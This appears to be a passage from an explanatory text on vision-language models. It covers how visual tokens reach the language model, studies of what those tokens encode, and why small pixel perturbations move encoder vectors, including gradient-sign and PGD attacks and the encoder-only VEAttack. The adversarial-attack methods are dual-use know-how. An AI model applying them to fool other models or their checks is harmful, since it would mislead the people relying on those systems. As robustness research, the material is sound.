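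Suharitdamrong and colleagues compared cross-attention with placing visual tokens in the input sequence. They used the same encoder and training data for both methods and tested them on five language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their version of cross-attention omitted the condensing step so that both methods had the same number of visual tokens. Placing the tokens in the sequence gave the best results overall, and cross-attention did much worse, especially on video and on reading text in images. The researchers attribute this to visual tokens in the sequence exchanging information in every layer, which allows letters spread over several patches to be combined into a word. They trained all versions for the same number of passes through the data, but the joined sequence requires more computation per pass, so the gap might have been smaller if both methods had used the same amount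 of computation.

### The joined sequence

For models that place the image in the input, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write the sequence as

$$x=[\,p_1,\dots,p_{T_v},\ e_1,\dots,e_{T_t}\,],$$

with $T_v$ visual tokens followed by the vectors $e$ of $T_t$ text tokens. In LLaVA, the developer's standing instructions come before the image and the user's question comes after it. All positions pass through the same layers.

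Each position in a language model can normally attend only to itself and earlier positions. When the image comes before the question, the question's vectors can therefore take in information from the image, but the visual tokens cannot depend on the question. Inside the language model, the visual token for the top-left corner also cannot attend to the one for the bottom-right corner, but the encoder has already mixed information between the two.

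In Muse Glimmer, the 448 × 448 image leaves the encoder as a 32 × 32 grid of patch tokens. The connector first merges each 2 × 2 block of neighbours with an operation called pixel-shuffle, which stacks four vectors into one longer vector. This gives 16 × 16 = 256 vectors of 4 × 1,536 = 6,144 numbers. Stacking discards nothing, unlike the pooling in Gemma 3. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the vectors then pass through a two-layer adapter and a linear layer that brings them to 6,656 numbers. Finally, a normalisation with no learned weights divides each vector $u$ by the root mean square of its entries:

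$$p=\frac{u}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}u_k^2}},\qquad d=6{,}656.$$

After this step every visual token has a length of $\sqrt{6{,}656}\approx 82$, so only its direction can carry information. Each visual token covers 28 × 28 pixels. With a question of 20 text tokens, 256 of the 276 vectors in the joined sequence come from the image. The largest images the model accepts produce 4,096 visual tokens.

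### A fixed list and an open space

The vector for each text token is a row copied from a table. Muse Glimmer's table has 202,048 rows, one for each vocabulary entry, and each row contains 6,656 numbers. A user can choose the rows and their order by typing, but cannot insert a vector that isn't in the table.

A visual token can be any vector the connector can produce, not just one from a fixed table. The 28 × 28 pixels behind one of Muse Glimmer's visual tokens contain 2,352 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so those pixels alone can have more than $10^{5{,}000}$ different contents. The token also depends on the rest of the image. Because the number of digital images is finite, so is the number of visual tokens, but for practical purposes they form a continuous range. A program that checks inputs therefore has no list of valid visual tokens to consult.

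The connector limits which vectors the language model can receive. A single matrix that maps 1,024 numbers to 4,096 can reach only a 1,024-dimensional part of the larger space, and Muse Glimmer's normalisation fixes the length of each vector. But neither limit rounds a visual token to the nearest member of a list, so a small displacement of a patch token can pass through to the language model.

### How far visual tokens lie from words

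Researchers call the separation between image and text vectors the modality gap. *TokenSwap* (2026) uses the same term for the accuracy that a model loses when pictures replace some of the words in a question. That loss was 13.5 percentage points with one picture and about 20 with more. This second gap is a difference in test scores rather than a property of the vectors, though the two may be related.

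Kim and colleagues trained a LLaVA-style model built on Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model, and computed the cosine similarity between each visual token at the input and every word embedding in the vocabulary. The highest similarity was only about 0.1 for most patches. The nearest entries were unrelated to the picture and included fragments such as "_status" and strings of tab characters.

A cosine of 0.1 is close to what chance would give. Qwen2.5-3B uses vectors of 2,048 numbers, and if you compared a random vector of that size with 150,000 others, the highest cosine would be roughly 0.1. Word embeddings aren't random, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that "nearest word" means very little at this point in the model.

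When the researchers converted the same model's final vectors at the visual positions into words, however, many of the words fitted the patch. Patches of a cat gave "tail" and "belly", for example. These examples are better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does, because the researchers selected which patches to display and chose two of the top three words by hand.

Visual tokens also resemble one another much more than text tokens do. Lee and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.38 between the visual tokens that a LLaVA-style connector produces, compared with 0.04 between text tokens. They attribute this to the encoder, where repeated attention makes an image's patches increasingly alike in the upper layers.

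*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) finds that visual tokens fall into distinct groups. About 60% carry information about the particular image. The rest are nearly the same for every image, and their closest vocabulary entries are fragments such as "igh" and "jav". The informative tokens lie closer to the text vectors, so an average over all positions understates their overlap with language.

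### Comparing visual tokens with words in context

A visual token may have more in common with a word that the language model has processed in context than with a row of the vocabulary table, because the token has already been through dozens of attention layers in the encoder. The row for "bank" is the same in a sentence about a river and in one about a loan. The vectors for the two uses separate only as the language model's layers mix in the surrounding words.

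LatentLens tests this idea. Krojer and colleagues passed about three million short image descriptions through a language model and stored the vectors of their words at eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary entry and layer. For each visual token, the program finds the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it and returns the words and descriptions they came from. For example, one patch of a clock tower matched "clocks" in the phrase "stone tower with gold clocks".

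The researchers compared LatentLens with two older methods that also need no training. EmbeddingLens finds the rows of the vocabulary table nearest to a vector, as Kim and colleagues did. LogitLens multiplies the vector by the matrix that the language model uses to choose its next word, and reports the words with the highest scores. This can be misleading, because the next word doesn't necessarily describe the current patch. On an image of written text, LatentLens matched one visual token to "couch", the word in the patch, while LogitLens returned "potato", a plausible next word.

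For the main experiment, Krojer and colleagues built nine models by joining each of three language models to each of three encoders. They froze both and trained only a three-layer connector on detailed captions. They also tested six published models. For each model and layer, they sampled 100 patches and used GPT-5 to judge the five words from each method. GPT-5 received the image with a red box around the patch and its neighbours, and classified each related word as concrete (visible in the box), abstract (an associated idea) or global (visible elsewhere in the image). A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words was related.

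To check the judge, the researchers annotated 1,020 cases themselves. GPT-5 agreed with their majority verdict in 84.4% of cases. Since agreement on a yes-or-no judgment can arise by chance, they also report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The value was 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good enough for comparing methods, though the annotators were also the inventors of the method.

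On average across models and layers, GPT-5 judged 68% of visual tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with LogitLens. The test is lenient, since a token counts as interpretable even if only one word matches and that word describes something elsewhere in the picture. But lenience alone does not explain the result, because the same test gave about 12% after only 100 of the 12,000 training steps, when the connector had learned very little. Most of the matching words were concrete.

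Results for individual published models vary widely around the average. Molmo-7B-D reached 86%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct reached 55% to 62%. Two larger models, with 32 and 34 billion parameters, reached only 33% to 35%. LatentLens still outperformed the older methods on these two, but the claim that most visual tokens resemble words doesn't hold for them.

Krojer and colleagues also varied the training to find out why visual tokens resemble words for what their patches show. Replacing the three-layer connector with a single matrix changed the interpretable share by only 0.2 percentage points, so the mapping doesn't have to be complicated. DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, gave results similar to CLIP and SigLIP. The connector's training task mattered far more. When the researchers kept the same encoder but trained a connector only to answer whether an object was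 at the top or bottom of the image, the share fell from 72% to 38%, and the nearest words had no overlap with those of the caption-trained version.

### Where the two kinds of vector meet

The stored vectors come from several layers, so LatentLens also shows which layer's text a visual token resembles most. In most of the models, visual tokens at the input matched text from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16 of about 30, rather than from the first layers, as might be expected. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap, and all six published models showed it. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) describes the same contrast between visual tokens, which enter the language model with their meaning already organised, and text tokens, which acquire theirs gradually.

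The first layers also change visual tokens very little. In the nine models with frozen language models, the cosine similarity between a visual token and its starting value often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4.

The length of the visual vectors probably explains much of why the early layers change their direction so little. Visual tokens in these models are often 10 to 100 times as long as text vectors, and each layer adds an update to the existing vector. An update at right angles to a vector of the same length turns it by 45 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.71 with the original. If the vector is 50 times as long as the update, the cosine is 0.9998. Fan and colleagues tested this explanation by shrinking the visual tokens to a hundredth of their length. The early layers then transformed them much as they transform text,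 but the model understood images less well. When the researchers instead trained versions that inserted the visual tokens at layer 4, 5 or 6, average scores were slightly higher than the original model's, so the early layers seem to contribute little to processing images.

Image and text vectors can merge closer to the output. Suharitdamrong and colleagues projected the vectors from each layer onto the three directions in which they varied most. The two groups formed separate narrow cones in the middle layers and had merged by the final layers. They merged only when the visual tokens were part of the input sequence, and stayed apart in every layer when the model used Flamingo-style cross-attention instead. The plots come from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and a three-dimensional projection can hide separation in other dimensions.

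How visual tokens change across the language model's layers also depends on the connector. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) compared LLaVA-NeXT with OmniFusion, which has a more elaborate connector. In LLaVA-NeXT, the directions of the visual tokens became more similar towards the middle layers and then less similar. In OmniFusion, their similarity was low throughout.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

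Kim and colleagues conclude that visual tokens are poorly aligned with the language model's input space, while Krojer and colleagues find most of them interpretable even at the input. The results are compatible because the two groups compared visual tokens with different things. When Krojer and colleagues used the vocabulary table on models built on Qwen2, an earlier version of the same language model, fewer than 20% of visual tokens were interpretable, which is similar to Kim's result. The same comparison gave 34% to 62% with OLMo, another open language model, so the distance from the vocabulary also varies between language models.

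| Study | Compared with | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Vocabulary table | Highest cosine at the input | About 0.1 |
| Fan and colleagues | Vocabulary table | Annotated label among the five nearest entries at the input | About 2% of visual tokens on objects |
| Krojer and colleagues | Vocabulary table | At least one of five words related to the image, average over layers | 32% |
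| Krojer and colleagues | Words in context | At least one of five words related to the image, average over layers | 68% |

Different criteria explain much of the difference between 2% and 32%. For a patch of a dog's ear, GPT-5 would count "fur" or "brown" as a match, but Fan and colleagues required the label "dog". By their measure, the share rose to about 10% after the seventh layer.

Late merging is also compatible with early interpretability. Suharitdamrong and colleagues compared image and text vectors within the same layer. In the early layers the text vectors do not yet reflect their context, so the two groups lie apart even if the visual tokens already resemble text from a later layer. Training also affects how much the visual tokens change. Krojer and colleagues kept the language model frozen in their nine main models, and the visual tokens in those models changed little. In Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct,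 whose developers also trained the language model on images, the cosine similarity between a visual token and its starting value fell from 0.96 to 0.10. Kim, Suharitdamrong and their colleagues also trained their language models, which may be why they saw so much change towards the output.

Researchers disagree more substantially about whether the language model needs to process the image further. Kim and colleagues trained models in which visual tokens could not attend to one another inside the language model. Scores on reading text and charts fell by 16.7 points with a 3-billion-parameter language model, but by only 4.2 with a 7-billion-parameter one. In a similar experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Fan and colleagues found that scores fell by 16.8 points on locating objects in the image and 1.5 on reading text, but did not fall on general questions. The further processing seems to matter most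 for smaller models and for tasks that depend on position.

### Which visual tokens affect the answer

A visual token that resembles the word "clocks" does not necessarily make the model mention a clock. Krojer and colleagues say they did not study how the words found by LatentLens relate to the model's answers. Removing visual tokens tests their effect on the answers more directly. When Fan and colleagues removed the largest uninformative group, about 30% of the total, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score rose from 52.7 to 53.7. Removing the same number of other visual tokens at random lowered it to 50.1.

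Đukić and colleagues instead sorted visual tokens by how much each patch's similarities to the other patches differed from those in DINOv2, whose patch tokens follow the outlines of objects closely. Patches that differed a lot tended to hold information about the whole image rather than their own location. In two sizes of LLaVA 1.5 and three of Gemma 3, removing these patches harmed counting and spatial reasoning less than removing patches that matched DINOv2.

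The informative visual tokens can hold a lot of information. Fan and colleagues drew single objects and short strings small enough to fit inside one patch, then asked the model about them. The model recognised only six of the objects, but it also gave the right colour and number for five of those. It could read "Jack" from a single patch, although it often failed on strings that its vocabulary splits into several tokens. When an object's colour differed from the background, the model tended to report the background colour.

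## Why can a tiny change in pixels move the vectors so far?

Training usually gives similar images similar vectors, but small perturbations can break this pattern. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) describes a search for such perturbations on several vision transformers for medical images. Some perturbations gave almost identical images very different vectors. Others made one image's vector match that of a very different image without noticeably changing the picture. Part of the reason is arithmetic that applies even to a single weighted sum.

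### Small changes that add up

Consider an output that is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this output by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$, whatever the image shows. If no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the largest possible change is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\delta_i=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|.$$

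An attacker reaches this maximum by raising every pixel value with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowering every one with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$, so that all the contributions have the same sign.

A 448 × 448 colour image has $n$ = 602,112 pixel values. Suppose all the weights have the same size $m$ but differ in sign. The aligned perturbation then changes the output by $\varepsilon m n$. Random noise that raises or lowers each value by $\varepsilon$ with equal probability mostly cancels, so its typical effect is only $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. The aligned perturbation's effect is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{602{,}112}$, or about 776. With $m=0.001$ and a budget of 4/255, the aligned perturbation moves the output by 9.4 and the noise typically moves it by 0.012, although both change every pixel value by exactly 4/255. If the weights instead followed a bell curve centred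 on zero, the ratio would still be about 619.

The full factor applies only to an output that depends on every pixel. In the first step of Muse Glimmer's encoder, each entry of a patch's vector depends on 588 pixel values, so alignment can increase the shift by a factor of at most about 24. Attention later combines the patches, so small shifts in many of them can add up.

Goodfellow and colleagues based their linear explanation of adversarial examples on this sum and demonstrated it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits perturbed with a budget of 0.25. A perturbation that large would ruin a photograph, but people can still read the digits because they are almost entirely black and white. A model can therefore have this weakness without depth or complicated non-linear behaviour.

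### How gradients find the direction

In a network with many layers, the most damaging direction comes from the gradient of the loss, $\nabla_x L$, rather than from a single list of weights. The gradient contains one number per pixel value, which measures how quickly the loss changes as that value changes slightly. Every operation in a vision transformer, including matrix multiplication, softmax and normalisation, has a derivative, so backpropagation can compute the gradient by multiplying these derivatives together from the output back to the pixels.

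The search takes little compute because one forward and one backward pass through the encoder give the derivatives for all 602,112 pixel values. Estimating them by changing one value at a time would take more than 602,112 forward passes. Developers also use backward passes to train the encoder, so any encoder they can train with gradients can also provide gradients for its input.

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method uses the gradient once and changes every pixel value by the full budget, $\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. With a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images. The method assumes that the gradient stays roughly the same over the whole step. Projected gradient descent drops this assumption by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

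$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\big)\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. If a step moves a pixel value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns it to the edge of the allowed range. With a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255, a pixel value of 128 whose gradient stays positive reaches its limit of 132 after four steps and stays there. If changes elsewhere in the image reverse the sign of its gradient, the value moves back down. This formula raises the loss, as in an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack subtracts the step to lower the loss for the chosen target.

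PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports an experiment with 100,000 random starts per example. The final losses fell in a narrow range, so the researchers argued that a model that resists PGD should also resist other attacks that rely only on gradients. This argument is empirical, not a proof, but it helped make PGD the usual benchmark attack, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes.

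The loss can measure the distance between the encoder's vectors for the original and perturbed images, without using a label or a sentence. Computing the gradient then requires only the encoder. This loss does not measure how the shift in the vectors affects the generated text.

### Competing explanations

Gradients locate a sensitive direction, but they don't explain why trained networks have so many of them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that researchers still have no consensus on this. The main explanations make different predictions:

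| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The effects of many pixels add up almost linearly | The network is close to linear between an image and its perturbed version |
| Images contain predictive patterns that people do not use | A network can learn real classes from perturbations alone |
| Features share directions in the network's vectors | Attacks fail when features stop overlapping |
| Networks assign far too many images to each class | More robust networks assign a smaller range of images to a class |
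| Dot-product attention has unbounded sensitivity | Transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks |
| Training does not constrain the vectors of neighbouring images | The same architecture becomes more resistant with a different objective |

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the first prediction. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they apply different linear formulas in different regions of the input space. The researchers calculated exactly where a network changes formula along a straight line from an image. Read strictly, the linear explanation predicts that an image and its perturbed version lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the network changed formula more often in the direction of the fast gradient sign method than in random directions. Salvatore and colleagues add that PGD would have little advantage over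 a single step if networks were close to linear.

These findings rule out the strict version of the linear explanation, but many small effects can still add up in a network that is only roughly linear. A bigger gap in the explanation is that a large sum isn't necessarily harmful. If all the weights in the earlier example were positive, the output would measure average brightness, and the worst perturbation would brighten the whole image by 4/255. The output would again move by 9.4, but photographs differ in average brightness by much more than 4/255, so the shift would be unremarkable. The sum does harm when the weights respond to faint patterns that vary little between ordinary images. An explanation therefore has to account for why networks learn such weights.

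### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that networks learn these weights because the faint patterns help them classify images. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

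$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ but fails the second for every $\gamma$. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, even if a person couldn't see it.

To test this, the researchers slightly perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it to a chosen target class, then labelled the image with that class. A perturbed photo of a dog might be labelled "cat" while still looking like a dog, so almost the whole training set appeared mislabelled to a person. A new network trained only on these images classified unmodified test images with good accuracy. It could not have learned real classes from the perturbations if they had been meaningless noise that happened to cause errors in one network.

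In one version, the target class depended on the original class, so every dog might be labeled "cat". Relying on the visible content would then consistently give the wrong answer on ordinary test images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) notes that networks could still learn the non-robust features here.

A second experiment removed the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image and changed it until an adversarially trained network (one trained on perturbed images) gave it almost the same internal vector as a chosen training image. The resulting image contained mainly the features that network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy on both clean and perturbed test images. When they built the images with a standard network instead, the classifier remained accurate on clean images but lost almost all its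 robustness, so the reconstruction process itself is unlikely to have caused the robustness.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation does not cover every perturbation. They cite adversarial examples that Nakkiran constructed, which do not rely on non-robust features, so a network trained on them learns nothing that generalises. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one network's weights.

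It is also unclear whether robust and non-robust features are separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that some of the small, meaningless-looking patterns are entangled with those of robust features. The faint texture that pushes a network towards "cat" may therefore act partly through the same parts of the network as ears and whiskers do.

### Features that share directions

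A network may need to represent more features than its vectors have dimensions. It can do this by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ of length 1 and strength $a_i$, then the network's vector is $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$, and reading out feature $j$ gives

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

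The sum on the right is interference from other features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this interference is usually small because few features are active at once, but a perturbation can activate many overlapping features whose contributions have the same sign.

Suppose 1,000 features each have a cosine of 0.05 or −0.05 with the direction for "dog". An ordinary image that activates ten of them at strength 1 would typically shift the "dog" reading by about 0.16. A perturbation that changed all 1,000 by just 0.02, with signs chosen so that the effects add up, would shift it by 1. This is the same sum as in the linear example, with features instead of pixels.

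Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on an artificial task in which each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. They could therefore recalculate the true answer after any perturbation. They trained small networks to compress the evidence for up to 90 classes into fewer dimensions, which forced the class directions to overlap. PGD found perturbations that closely matched those calculated from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, the directions no longer overlapped, and all 1,000 attack attempts failed at every perturbation limit tested.

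Results on images were weaker. The researchers trained vision transformers on small pictures from ten classes and gave the final classification layer a vector of only two to ten numbers. For each successful attack, they compared how strongly the perturbation pushed towards each class with how much that class's direction overlapped with the direction of the attack. They left out the original and target classes, which would match trivially. One attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also suppressed "horse" and amplified "ship", as expected from the overlaps.

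The correlation was 0.89 when the vector had only two numbers, but the network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With ten numbers, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation dropped to 0.16, so overlap between class directions explains little about attacks on a network with enough dimensions for its classes. Overlap in earlier layers might explain more, but the main experiments measured only the last one. Strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, raised the correlation to 0.79 even without an explicit limit on the vector's size, because it led the network to use fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

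Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and changed the amount of superposition by varying how often the features were active. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip when features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so vulnerability and superposition influenced each other.

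Gorton and Lewis tested whether more robust versions of ResNet18, a real image classifier, have less superposition. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's vectors from a few features at a time, and found that these worked better on the more robust versions. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, since overlapping features are harder to separate, but the measure is indirect. They had no way to test the reverse, by reducing superposition in ResNet18 and seeing whether it became more robust.

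Gorton and Lewis also argue that superposition can explain why networks learned from the apparently mislabelled images. A perturbation that activates a combination of useful features through interference would still carry information about real classes. The experiment therefore shows that perturbations can contain useful information, but not whether they contain separate non-robust features or overlapping robust ones.

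### How many images count as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues consider the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. They call it the class's perceptual manifold. If this set extends in nearly every direction of the image space, then any picture is probably close to some member of it. In a toy model where the set is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of $D$ dimensions, the expected squared distance from a random image is

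$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{distance}^2\big]\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}}-R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's effective radius. For a 32 × 32 colour picture, $D$ = 3,072. The squared distance is about 500 for a set with few dimensions and about 50 for one with all 3,072, while two random images are about 512 apart.

To measure real networks, the researchers started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network assigned the class a high probability. They repeated this many times and estimated the dimension of the resulting set of images as $(\sum_j\lambda_j)^2/\sum_j\lambda_j^2$, where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$th principal direction. If three variances were equal and the rest were zero, the estimate would be 3. For an ordinary classifier of 32 × 32 pictures, it was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class.

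Their test of CLIP is especially relevant because developers build image encoders of this kind into vision-language models. They searched for images with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom", although real photographs usually reach only about 0.3 with simple captions. The images they found looked like noise, and the estimated dimension of the set was above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A string of random letters gave much the same result as the meaningful captions.

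Across 18 classifiers, the set tended to have fewer dimensions in the more robust ones. It had about 250 in the most robust classifier, and for a few classes the search produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer instead of noise. No one had trained any of these networks to reduce the dimension, so this correlation does not show that reducing it would make a network robust.

The method also complicates the causal claim because each search began from fresh noise. If a network needs only a small change to become confident, the final images will be almost as varied as the noise they started from, and their estimated dimension will be high. A high dimension may therefore partly result from the network's sensitivity rather than explain it. The CLIP results are still strong evidence that high similarity to a caption does not guarantee that the image shows what the caption describes.

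### Is attention to blame?

Attention might seem a natural suspect in a vision transformer. Mathematicians describe a function's sensitivity by its Lipschitz constant, the smallest $K$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le K\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that ordinary dot-product attention has no such constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

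The case where each token's vector is a single number shows why. When a token's value is zero, all its attention scores are zero, so its output is the plain average of all the tokens. Changing the value slightly gives some tokens more weight and others less. This barely moves the average if the other tokens are close together, but moves it a lot if they are far apart. The output's rate of change grows with the variance of the tokens. With the learned weights set to 1, the rate is about 1 if the other tokens are split equally between −1 and 1, and about 100 if they are split equally between −10 and 10. Because the variance has no upper limit, the rate has none either.

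In a transformer, however, normalisation fixes the scale of the vectors that attention receives. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) show in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that the sensitivity is then finite and grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ tokens. In the language models BERT and GPT-2, they measured growth of about $n^{1/4}$ on ordinary text, although inputs constructed for the purpose reached the $\sqrt{n}$ rate. If the same rates hold for images, going from 256 patches to 1,024 would double the worst-case sensitivity and raise the typical sensitivity by about 40%. The lack of an overall limit is therefore little guide to how sensitive an encoder with normalised inputs is. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) describes the link between the lack of a limit and poor robustness as theoretical.

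A finite constant can still be large. In both transformers and convolutional networks, multiplying the constants of successive layers gives an upper bound for the whole network. Fifty layers that each magnify a change by up to 1.2 times could therefore magnify it by up to 9,100 times together, though the actual figure is usually much lower. *CertViT* (2023) first replaces dot-product attention in pretrained transformers with a distance-based version, which has a finite constant for all inputs of a given length, and then limits the size of the whole network's constant.

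### Transformers compared with convolutional networks

If attention were the main cause, transformers should be more vulnerable than convolutional networks. Early comparisons suggested that they were much more robust. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) attributes this to unfair tests, in which the networks differed in size, training data and training strategy. In its experiments, convolutional networks trained with the transformers' recipes were about as robust as transformers to adversarial perturbations, including attacks that alter a single patch of the image.

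Transformers did perform better on unusual, unperturbed images, and the 2021 experiments traced this advantage to self-attention. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, cites accuracies of 28.1% for vision transformers and 6.5% for comparable convolutional networks on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs chosen from those that a convolutional network had misclassified. This selection probably favours transformers somewhat. Handling unusual photographs is also different from resisting a perturbation optimised against the network.

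Newer studies have not established whether transformers or convolutional networks are more robust. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) summarises a 2022 study by Mo and colleagues in which transformers with standard training did not necessarily outperform convolutional networks under attack. It also describes a 2024 training method by Dingeto and Kim that made transformers more robust than convolutional networks. Studies of medical images have found transformers more resilient, but they used attacks developed for convolutional networks. *In Transformer We Trust?* reports that convolutional networks are more resilient to attacks on an image's phase, the positions of the light and dark waves that make up the picture.

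Both architectures fail badly without special training, and which one fails more depends on the training method and the type of attack. Attention is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the problem.

### What training leaves open

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, unlike a linear model, whose output changes at the same rate everywhere, a deep network can in principle give the same output for every image near a training example and still separate the classes. Standard training does not require this stability, and neither do the CLIP and SigLIP losses, which never compare an image with an altered copy of itself.

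Adding random noise to training images does little to protect a network against adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with every pixel value randomly raised or lowered by 0.25. It misclassified 86.2% of images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, random noise almost never lines up with the damaging direction. Training on perturbations computed against the network itself protects it much better, which supports the prediction that a different objective makes the same architecture more resistant.

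This explanation is compatible with most of the others because it is about why the sensitivity persists, while explanations based on predictive patterns and overlapping features are about where it comes from. An objective that rewards only correct matches does not train the encoder to ignore a faint but useful pattern, or to separate two features that rarely occur together.

Training data matters as well as the objective. Ilyas and colleagues obtained a fairly robust classifier with an ordinary objective by changing the training images. But they needed an adversarially trained network to make those images, so adversarial training still influenced the classifier through the data.

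## What happens to the model's answers when the vectors move?

An attack that uses only the vision encoder shifts the patch tokens without using any question or answer. The shift must pass through the connector and the language model before it can change an answer, and either could in principle cancel it out. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed mathematically how the shift passes through the connector and measured its effect on the answers.

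VEAttack uses PGD to lower the average cosine similarity between the patch tokens of the original and perturbed images. This grey-box attack needs only the encoder's weights.

### Through the connector

Let $z_v$ be the table of patch tokens, with one row per patch, and let $\Delta z_v$ be the change that the perturbation causes. A linear connector multiplies the table by a matrix $W$, so the visual tokens change by $\Delta z_m=\Delta z_v W$. The first proposition in *VEAttack* puts a lower limit on this change:

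$$\|\Delta z_m\|_F\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta z_v\|_F .$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so it measures the total size of the change over all patches. The smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}(W)$, is the smallest factor by which $W$ can scale a vector's length. Since $W$ scales the length of each row of the table by at least this factor, it scales the norm of the whole table by at least this factor too.

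For a two-dimensional example, take a connector that doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \sigma_{\min}(W)=0.5 .$$

A displacement of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5. The connector turns it into (0.6, 0.2), which has length 0.63, above the guaranteed minimum of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A displacement of (0, 0.5) is equally long but becomes (0, 0.25), which has exactly the minimum length. If the connector multiplied the second entry by zero instead of 0.5, this displacement would become (0, 0), and the guaranteed minimum would be zero.

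The proposition therefore requires the connector's smallest singular value to be above zero. LLaVA's connector can meet this condition because it maps 1,024 numbers to 4,096, so it doesn't have to discard any direction. Mei and colleagues measured a value of about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which means the connector would preserve at least about 60% of the displacement's length.

However, the connector in LLaVA 1.5 has two matrices with a GELU function between them, so a bound for one matrix doesn't automatically hold for the whole connector. Other designs depart further from the assumption. Gemma 3 pools blocks of 16 patch tokens, so changes that cancel out within a block can disappear. Muse Glimmer rescales every visual token to the same length, which removes any change that affects only a token's length. An attack is unlikely to produce only these kinds of changes, so a large displacement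 will probably still reach the language model, but the proposition doesn't guarantee it.

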